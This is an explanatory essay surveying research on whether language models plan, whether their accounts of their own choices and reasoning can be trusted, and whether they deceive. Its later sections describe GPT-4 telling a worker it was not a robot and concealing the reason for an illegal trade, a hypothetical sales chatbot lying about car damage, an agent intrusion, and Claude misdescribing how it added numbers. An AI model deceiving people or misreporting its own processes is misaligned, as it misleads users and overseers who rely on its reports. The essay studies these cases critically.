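LeCun expected language models to go off course in long answers. A more basic objection is that they cannot plan at all, because a system that only predicts the next word cannot choose that word for the sake of a later one. Planning, in this minimal sense, means choosing a step because of where it leads. People who deny that language models can do this give at least three reasons, which they often run together but which need separate answers. They say that developers trained the models only to predict the next word, that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, and that the usual training method lets a model succeed by shortcuts that don't require looking ahead.

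### "Just" a next-word predictor

Some critics conclude that a language model cannot plan because it is trained to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner, who named the redescription fallacy, define it as concluding that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity merely because one can describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms. A piano is a set of hammers that hit strings, but it can still produce harmony. Millière and Buckner allow that such an argument works if there is also evidence that systems of this kind inherently lack the capacity. For example, "a piano only hits strings with hammers, so it cannot make a held note grow louder" is a good argument, because we know that a struck string fades.

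A critic of language models therefore needs a further premise, such as "no system that outputs only next-word probabilities can take later words into account". This premise is false. Suppose a model has to answer the question "What large animal has a trunk?" with an article and a noun. The first word will be "a" or "an", and its correct probability depends on the noun:

P("an") = the sum of P(noun) over all nouns that begin with a vowel sound

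If the answer is 90% likely to be "elephant" and 10% likely to be "mammoth", "an" should get a probability of 90%. A network that predicts "an" well must somehow take account of a word it has not yet written. It might do this without first selecting "elephant", since it could have learned to associate such questions with "an" directly. We would need measurements from inside the network to know which it does.

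In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make the same point more generally. Because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities, a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce any distribution of texts, including a careful planner's. This shows that such a predictor could exist, but not that training will produce one.

Philosophers have also objected to the word "just". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why critics call a language model a next-token predictor when they could go further and call it a number cruncher. They answer that predicting words became the model's function because developers adjusted its numbers until it predicted words well. But later development can change a function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer added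 colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers still consider it a water displacer because its makers never improved it for lubrication. Post-training makes a language model more like Play-Doh, since developers optimise it to answer questions and give advice.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a model is "just" a next-word predictor, but a weak one to doubts about whether it can plan. Children could already squeeze Play-Doh into shapes when it was sold as a wallpaper cleaner. A product's function determines the standard we should hold it to, but not what it can do.

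Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the slogan explains too little. A model trained on texts about baseball and one trained on texts about baking both predict the next word, so next-word prediction cannot explain why only the second can describe how to whisk an egg. They compare the slogan to the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, the view that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread copies of themselves while damaging the genome they belong to, and biologists who look only at competition between genes miss how the whole genome has to function. Similarly, an account of how a model assembles text token by token leaves out the structure the model has learned. A critic could accept all this and still ask whether that structure includes anything like a plan.

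In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that next-token prediction shaped a language model's network without determining what its calculations look like, and that assuming otherwise confuses two levels. He compares this to evolution, which shaped human beings for reproduction, although somebody doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory inputs, and the person doing the sum isn't thinking about that either. Alexander cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. The network uses positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space to represent quantities such as the number of characters so far, and compares these quantities by rotating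 the curves, a method nobody could have inferred from the training task.

The comparison with evolution shows that the critics' inference is invalid, but not that language models plan, since evolution also produced organisms that do not plan, such as oysters.

Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as an example of the "just" view, but he has rejected that reading of his work. He had written that a bare-bones language model does not really know anything because all it does is sequence prediction. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he regrets the wording and explains that he meant to urge care in using words such as "belief". He distinguishes the bare model from the systems built around it, such as chatbots, agents with tools and robots. This distinction also matters for planning, because "a language model cannot plan" could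 refer to one forward pass or to an agent that makes thousands of them, and it might be true of only one of these.

### A fixed amount of computation for each word

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, has a better argument. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a model asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, yes or no. No program can settle all such questions, and there is no upper limit on how long settling one can take. A model that must reply in one word spends no longer on a hard theorem than on an easy one, so some of its replies must be guesses.

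Unlike the slogan, this argument identifies a resource that the system lacks. Theorists have since made it precise. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all positions in the text at once, so a longer text requires more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that compare such networks with circuits made of simple logic gates. Four kinds of gate are enough: AND, OR, NOT, and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A few levels of these gates can reproduce the averaging that happens in one layer. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, it is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth.

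A transformer that answers immediately, and stores its numbers with realistic precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers and gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some power of the input's length. Problems in which every step depends on the last seem to lie outside TC⁰. One example is tracking five cups while somebody repeatedly swaps them. Another is deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from A to B, which is close to the core of planning, since a plan is a path from the present situation to the goal.

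"Seem to" is necessary because nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰, although most experts believe they do. The limit also applies only to problems of unlimited size, so a large network may follow ten or even a hundred swaps of the cups in a single pass. If the experts are right, every fixed network fails at some length, but we can't tell from the theory whether that length matters in practice.

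A chain of thought removes this limit, because each intermediate token adds another forward pass to the sequence of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves this by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the network adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's position, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote.

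| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | Whether a path leads from A to B through one-way connections |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

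These results concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't show that training finds such a setting, and the proofs use a slightly idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps will often take too much compute.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and noted that a chain of thought changes the nature of the original prompt or training. It does, but this is also how people use the models. A model that writes ten thousand words of working before it answers has not taken constant time. Applying the single-pass limit to the whole system is, in the terms of "Probing the Improbable", an error in the argument's model. Kambhampati's group also found in experiments that asking the models of the time for a chain of thought hardly improved their plans. But that result reflected what those models had learned,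 which further training could change.

### A path-finding task that defeats the usual training

Bachmann and Nagarajan thought critics had missed a deeper problem. LeCun worries that errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output, but he assumes the model has learned to predict each next token fairly well. Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a simple task in which the model never learns to do this.

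The cause lies in a method called teacher-forcing, the standard form of next-token training. The model predicts each token of an example answer after reading the true tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, several separate arms lead out from a central node, and each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives all the links in random order, together with the start and the goal, and has to write out the route. Suppose that the arms are 7 → 15 → 88 → 42 and 7 → 63 → 20 → 9, and that the goal is 42. A person can trace the route back from 42 to 88 to 15, since only one link leads to each node, and then write it down forwards. Under teacher-forcing, training goes wrong as follows:

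1. When the model has to predict 88, the text in front of it already includes 15. It can find the link that starts at 15 and copy the other end. The same trick then gives 42, and the model never has to consider the goal.
2. The trick is easy, so the model learns it early. From then on it predicts the later nodes perfectly, and they teach it nothing more.
3. Only the choice between 15 and 63 still requires looking ahead. To get it right, the model must trace the whole arm back internally, and one wrong step makes its choice no better than a guess. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, training has to search through 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations with almost no hint of which ones are close.
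4. When the trained model writes a route by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it without a mistake, usually to the wrong place.

The success rate should then be one divided by the number of arms, which is what Bachmann and Nagarajan found. They trained models on up to 200,000 examples until the models got every one right, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models found the route about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five. GPT-2 Large, already trained on ordinary language, failed in the same way as small models trained from scratch, and so did Mamba, which is not a transformer. To check the explanation, the researchers supplied a random first node. The models almost always followed that node's arm, except on graphs with many arms.

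Writing the route from the goal back to the start solved the problem, because each step then has only one option. Even small models learned this version. Another training method replaced the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole route from the list of links. Most models could not learn the training examples at all under this harsher method, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to write the route forwards. These networks can therefore represent the solution, but the original training method kept them from finding it.

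The counterexample concerns teacher-forced training on finished answers that contain no working before the first hard choice. Token-by-token writing does not explain the failure, because models that wrote the route backwards also worked that way and succeeded. The result does not apply to a model that first traces the route back in a chain of thought, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is compatible with other researchers' proofs that written steps make such problems learnable. Reinforcement learning also differs, because the model is not shown the correct route and gets a low score if it takes the wrong arm and ends at the wrong node.

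They suspect that ordinary text causes similar trouble. A novelist may decide on a character's past before writing the conflict it will resolve. A model that has already read about both can predict the resolution without learning how the novelist planned it. They did not test this, but if it were true of text in general, models trained only to predict the next token should show little sign of preparing for later words.

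### Rhymes prepared in advance

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, divide implicit planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an internal representation of some property of a goal word before reaching it. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words that come before the goal. A model that represented the rhyme early but didn't use it until the last word would be doing only forward planning.

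In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Maar and colleagues describe it, they gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it", and it finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity already contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the earlier words changed along with the last one. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a component for that word.

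This evidence of mechanism contradicts the claim that a next-word predictor never chooses a word for the sake of a later one. But it comes from a few examples in one closed model, and the method required so many resources that few others could repeat it.

Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights. They used ten families of rhymes, such as words in "-ing" and words in "-ight", with 85 first lines from each family to prepare the test and another 20 to run it. To push a model from "-ing" towards "-ight", they computed

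steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

They measured the activity at a single position, usually the last word of the first line, and added the vector only there. The model then generated the rest of the text without further intervention. For example, after a line about a bird's wing, Google's Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

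In all but a few of the models that were weakest at rhyming, the altered rhyme appeared about as often as the natural one did without steering. To test for backward planning, the researchers showed the model only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and had it fill in that word. If the rest of the line had led up to the rhyme, the model should often supply it without knowing that the line came from a poem. All the models did so more often than chance, and for steered lines they supplied the new rhyme at a similar rate. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads (components that carry information from one position to another) accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets the researchers examined.

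The same method worked on questions with one-noun answers. Steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the question mark made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it had written the noun. This held for all 23 models, including some with no post-training, so training on next-token prediction alone seems to be enough to produce some looking ahead. The signs were stronger in larger models and after post-training. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a real failure, but it does not extend to all text.

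### Information that is present but unused

The evidence for forward planning may have another explanation. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so altering the activity there may only change the information the model stores about that line. A model could retrieve the word's sound whenever it needed a rhyme, without planning ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) distinguishes between information that can be read from a network's activity and information the network uses. Ma and Rui first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the coming rhyme word from the activity at one position. The probes did well at the line break, especially in larger models. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary prose, and these predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies would.

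They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a different first line. In one pair, the original line ended in "fright" and the substitute in "fear". If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the model must have used the information at that position. The figures below show how often the rhyme changed in 100 attempts when they replaced the activity in all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
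|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on rhyme information stored at the line break. Five attention heads moved most of that information there. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word itself, although probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in several of them. Maar and colleagues similarly found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A probe's success is therefore a poor surrogate for whether a model uses the information, much as extra heartbeats were a poor surrogate for the risk of death.

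The low figures don't quite prove that the model doesn't use the information at the line break. Replacing that information leaves the original rhyme word in place, and a model with two sources might follow the stronger one. Maar and colleagues found such a backup in Gemma 3 27B, which could still plan well when they blocked its access to either the rhyme word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. Ma and Rui also used only five pairs of first lines.

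The study weakens the claim that models in general pick a rhyme at the end of the first line and retain it, but it weakens the evidence for backward planning much less. Wherever Llama or Qwen gets the rhyme from, the words in the middle of the line still make the rhyme more likely, and it is hard to explain an article that fits a noun not yet written as memory. The best-supported conclusion is that even small models adjust some words to suit later ones, and that at least a few larger models first form a separate representation of the ending.

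### From a line of verse to a long plan

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. The model had to satisfy one constraint, which the first line had already supplied. It didn't have to compare several routes, notice that one subgoal blocked another, or revise anything. Maar and colleagues themselves say that rhyming needs only limited planning, and that fairly simple programs could do it before large language models existed. The negative result for ordinary prose also suggests that models do not routinely choose particular words far in advance, although a probe for exact words would miss a vaguer plan, such as one to end with an objection.

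Maar and colleagues mention one case that may involve planning further ahead. When researchers use the prompt to nudge a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes a chain of thought that justifies that answer, which suggests that the conclusion shaped the reasoning. But this is only weak evidence that the model settled on its answer before it started to reason, because the nudge in the prompt can influence every word directly.

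Rhymes show that a next-word predictor can look ahead, but they are only weak evidence of competent long-range planning, because a model that rhymes well might still be unable to organise a dinner party. Tests of planning itself are more relevant to longer plans.

### Classical planning tests

In a classical planning problem, the model receives a list of possible actions, each action's conditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. It has to produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a program checks every step. The best-known example is Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Finding some valid plan is easy, since one can always put all the blocks on the table and build the required stacks from the bottom up.

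Kambhampati's group began testing language models on such problems in 2022, partly because existing claims of success seemed unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes two ways that studies could overstate a model's ability. In some, a person kept prompting the model until it produced a correct plan, so the success may have depended on that person's knowledge of the answer. Others accepted plans that nobody would carry out, such as outlines for a wedding, so conflicts between steps went unnoticed.

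In the group's own tests, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems when given no worked example, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356. The researchers then gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. With these names, GPT-4 solved one problem and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Kambhampati concluded that the models were doing "approximate retrieval", piecing together plans from similar text in their training data.

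At the time this was a sound inference. Changing the names in a problem preserves its logic but removes its resemblance to familiar text, so performance is far more likely to collapse if a model relies on that resemblance. But he went further and wrote that nothing in the training or use of language models even remotely suggests that they can reason in a principled way. That argument from mechanism gave no reason to expect the next models to fail.

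Later models did much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports results on 360 tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. The tasks were new, so the models could not have seen the answers, and a program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234. That difference is small enough to be luck, but the model is at least level with software that specialists designed for planning. GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners, while GPT-3.5, from the generation that Kambhampati first criticised, solved none.

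Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse when the researchers disguised all the names, but it remained competitive with the best planners. If it relied mainly on retrieving familiar plans, its score should have collapsed. McCoy and colleagues would predict roughly this smaller drop for any unfamiliar version of a task, and people also find a puzzle harder when meaningless symbols replace its words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a Blocksworld test that uses the same control, replacing "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3" without telling the model.

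None of this conflicts with the limit on a single forward pass, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 write long chains of thought before they answer. Kambhampati's practical advice to have a separate program check any plan a language model proposes also still holds, because a model that solves 245 of 360 tasks leaves almost a third unsolved. The tests also make planning easier in one respect, since they state every action and its effects in advance. An agent planning a research project must first find out what its options are and what they would lead to, and a high score on these tests is only indirect evidence that it can.

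## The secret number: when a chatbot's account of itself can be ruled out

The argument that a next-word predictor cannot plan failed because nobody can tell from the training task what a network computes. But sometimes we can rule out a claim about a language model without knowing what it computes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". It replies "DONE". After some other questions, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers "7". A person who gave that answer would be reporting an earlier choice. The chatbot can't be doing so if it has no hidden notes and would have named a different number on another run.

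### Why there was no secret

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a version of the argument that leaves little room for doubt:

1. A model's weights are fixed while people use it, so its internal state depends only on the tokens so far.
2. Set the program to take the most probable token every time until the final question. Every run of the game then has exactly the same text.
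3. The model is therefore in the same state in every run when the user asks for the number.
4. Now let the program draw the final answer at random from the model's probabilities. It may give 7 in one run and 3 in the next.
5. Nothing differed between the runs before that draw, so the model cannot have been holding a 7 in one and a 3 in the other.

The word "DONE" is no evidence of a choice either. The prompt requires it, so the model would write it whether or not it had chosen anything. The Bayes factor is therefore about 1.

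Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed. It is one of four errors he finds in research on AI deception. Switching off the randomness for the last answer too would not avoid the error. The model would then give the same number every time, but it would still compute that number after the question was added to the text.

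This argument is much more reliable than the ones about planning because its first step describes how the program works and doesn't depend on a theory of what training produces. In practice, two computers may round numbers differently, so the states are not always identical to the last digit. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for random numbers on two machines with different number formats, and the most likely answer was the same in 96% of comparisons. A rounding error could occasionally change an answer from 7 to 3, but that wouldn't mean the model had secretly chosen a number.

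### What happens when a choice exists

Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across the options. When he instead wrote in the instructions that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could reliably report a secret when they had one. He also had the program draw an option at random and added it to the text. The models' later answers followed that draw about 99% of the time, and so did their explanations of why they had chosen it.

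These results change how an earlier experiment should be interpreted. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which number it had picked, and treated the answer as the model's internal belief. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game, so they concluded that its hidden goal was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice existed and almost none when one was written into the text. The drift is therefore probably an artefact, since there was no hidden goal to change. Luo and colleagues' practical finding still holds, because their models also stayed consistent when the number was in the text.

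Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds made this observation before these experiments, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They considered the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. They argued that a chatbot playing the first role makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object. Users can test this if the chatbot lets them regenerate a reply. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers, but regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits equally well.

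Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a numerical test. They asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. An honest player that has settled on a number says yes only to that number. The chance of a yes to each question is then the chance that the player picked that number, so

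P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

They asked each question 200 times. Seven of the 17 models denied every number, so their sum was exactly 0. Three came fairly close to 1, including a version of GPT-4o with 1.09. But that version scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.005 when it was 1 to 40, so its good result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

A second test by Huang and colleagues is less convincing. They asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat, and it avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. They took the contradictions as a sign that it had no fixed object in mind. But when they told it the object at every step, the figure rose only to 21%, so most of the contradictions must have had some other cause.

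### A preference fixed by the prompt

The argument rules out a choice that differs between runs with the same text, but not a preference that is the same in every run. Ansari calculated the exact probability that models give to each number when asked for a random one. For the range 1 to 10, 7 was the most probable number in 28 of 33 tests of post-trained models. When Ansari started the answer for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, it gave practically all the probability to 17 for the range 1 to 30.

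If a model with such a strong preference played the secret-number game, it might say 17 on every run. Its internal state after "DONE" might already lead to 17, much as a few models store a rhyme at the end of one line before using it in the next. "I chose 17" would still be an odd way to describe a habit, but the argument from identical text can't show that the number was absent, so we would need evidence about the mechanism to find out.

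### Text the user cannot see

The argument also fails if the system holds anything the visible text leaves out. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot could record its object in a monologue hidden from the user, or in code within the visible conversation. It could also keep a note in stored memory. Further training between conversations would change the weights, so the same text could then produce a different state.

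*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model cannot keep such a secret if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the guesses so far leave two possible words, "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player asks about the letter J. The right reply depends on the word, but the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for its reply are also the same and cannot be right for both. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it does not apply to a model that picks "jazz" every time it receives the same opening, which is the exception for fixed preferences again.

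To test real models, they stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for the secret word, and in the others they asked about that word and about alternatives that also fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had given and no other. The figures show the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
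|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The same, plus one of four memory products | 0–6% | 6–14% | 2–6% | 2–8% |
| The same, plus all its earlier hidden reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The same, plus a private note rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The memory products did not help because they save what appears in the conversation, and the secret never appeared there. So one has to know whether the secret itself was saved, not just whether the chatbot "has memory". The same goes for hidden reasoning. A model might write "I'll pick 7" in its reasoning before it replies "DONE", but according to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn, so the choice is gone by the time the user asks for the number.

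A record doesn't guarantee consistency either. When the same models played a patient with a hidden illness, as they might for a medical student practising diagnosis, their success rates were only 16% to 82%, even with all their hidden reasoning kept.

The argument is about as strong as the chemical case against homeopathy for an open model on one's own computer. It is weaker for a commercial chatbot, because the user may not know what text the company adds or keeps. Any error is probably in what "Probing the Improbable" calls the model, here the description of the system, since it's hard to see how the theory could be wrong.

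### Thinking between conversations

Chatbots sometimes tell users that they have been thinking about yesterday's conversation, and some people fear that they scheme in the meantime. A language model computes only when a program sends it text. Once a reply is complete, nothing runs for that conversation until the next message arrives. If the product keeps no memory, a new conversation also starts with no trace of the old one. A plain chatbot that says it spent the night on a problem is therefore wrong, however detailed its account.

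The conclusion applies to the model but may not hold for the system around it. An agent program can call the model repeatedly while the user sleeps, saving its notes and feeding them back in. Shkolnikov describes this arrangement in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the software maintained the agents' state and kept the task going. For such a system, "I worked on it overnight" may be literally true, and the operator's logs would show whether it was.

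A harmful tendency can also persist without any thinking between conversations. If training has taught a model to mislead users whenever a certain subject comes up, that tendency is in the weights, so it is present at the start of every conversation. The argument therefore rules out continuous private plotting by a plain chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is safe.

### Schoolbook addition

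A chatbot's account of itself can also be wrong about something that did happen. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of components that people can interpret, and traced which ones led to the answer. Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get "about 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95, and the researchers found no sign of carrying the 1.

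Some evidence from the original network supports this. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model had to complete the year in a journal citation. Replacing it with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. But the copy is imperfect, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

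Researchers had to measure what the model did, because no argument from mechanism could have settled this case. Nothing about a language model prevents it from carrying a 1 within a forward pass. The model's explanation probably differed from its method because it learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, while training shaped its method directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a worse example: Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence of any calculation.

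### Can a model ever report its own state?

The secret-number argument shows that the model had no number to report. It doesn't show that everything a model writes about itself is invented, or how well a model can report a state that it does have. Researchers can test the latter by making the argument's first premise false. They alter the network's activity directly, so that two runs with identical text have different internal states, and check whether the model's reports differ accordingly.

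In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In the capitals example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. With the best injection strength and location, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that other details in their reports may be made up.

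In another of his experiments, he put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it said the word was intentional. This suggests that the model's account of its intentions depends partly on its earlier internal state, but it also shows how easily someone can create a false memory of an intention.

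Other groups have found the same ability in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking the model about it, so any success had to come from what remained in the model's internal state. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model for the place. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Qwen3 4B was right 54% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials. They also found a few attention heads that affect whether the model reports a change and others that help select the place. This is mechanistic evidence that the reports depend on the altered state.

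False alarms make some of these reports much less informative than others. With no injection, Gemma wrongly named a place about 12% of the time. A report of a change at the sixth place is 66% likely when there was a change there and, if the false alarms are spread evenly over the ten places, 1.2% likely when there was no change anywhere. This gives a Bayes factor of about 54. When Zou and colleagues labelled the places with digits in shuffled order, Llama gave a false alarm 87% of the time, and the Bayes factor falls to about 4.

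Models are also worse at identifying the change than at noticing it. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, commonly apples. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. Calling a trial "Trial 30" was enough to produce reports of apples.

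*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect these changes but questions whether this is introspection. A model might represent its own state as a state, or it might just react to an irregularity in its processing and then describe it. The distinction matters less when judging whether a report is reliable, because a detector can be reliable without representing what it detects. Training can make the detection far more reliable. The paper cites a Qwen model trained specifically for this task that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But the paper also warns that such training may install a mechanism for that one task, so the result gives little reason to trust the model's account of how it added two numbers.

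## Can a language model deceive?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, but few people would call that a lie, because nothing suggests that the falsehood served a purpose. GPT-4 told a worker that it was not a robot, and in a simulation it hid the reason for an illegal trade. Whether these two cases count as deception is harder to judge, and depends partly on what the word means.

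### Two meanings of deception

The traditional definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. Many philosophers think this is too broad, because it covers a person who passes on an outdated train time in good faith. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts that philosophers also disagree about whether omissions count and whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false.

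A common way to narrow the definition is to require intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a version by Francis Ward and colleagues, in which S deceives T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe that the claim is true.

If language models have no intentions, they never meet the first condition, and no model has ever deceived anyone in this sense. A model without beliefs would still meet the third condition, because it would not believe the claim.

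The same paper adapts the definition to algorithms. An algorithm is deceptive if it causes somebody to act as though a false claim were true but does not itself operate as though the claim were true. A poker program that bets heavily on a weak hand fits this definition. Its opponents fold as if the hand were strong, but the program calculates its bets using the fact that the hand is weak. Programs could bluff in this way long before language models existed, and people who lost money to them did not suppose that the programs had intentions.

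This second meaning is functional deception, which is behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs to some end, with or without intent. "Systematically" and "to some end" exclude ordinary errors. The study that ChatGPT invented for Davis could have misled him, but one such case doesn't show that the falsehood served any end.

The objection that a language model has no intentions is therefore a good reply to the claim that it deceives intentionally, but not to the claim that it deceives functionally. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximise sales of used cars, and it starts telling buyers that damaged cars have never been in an accident, but only when the buyers cannot check. They lose the same amount of money whether or not the chatbot has intentions. Its lack of intentions might affect whom we blame, but it would not be a reason to keep using the chatbot.

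Intention may still matter for predicting what a system will do next. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats the two definitions as complementary for roughly this reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because it cannot stop looking like a stick. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. One can distinguish the last two cases by changing what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

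### Fragile performance and causal history

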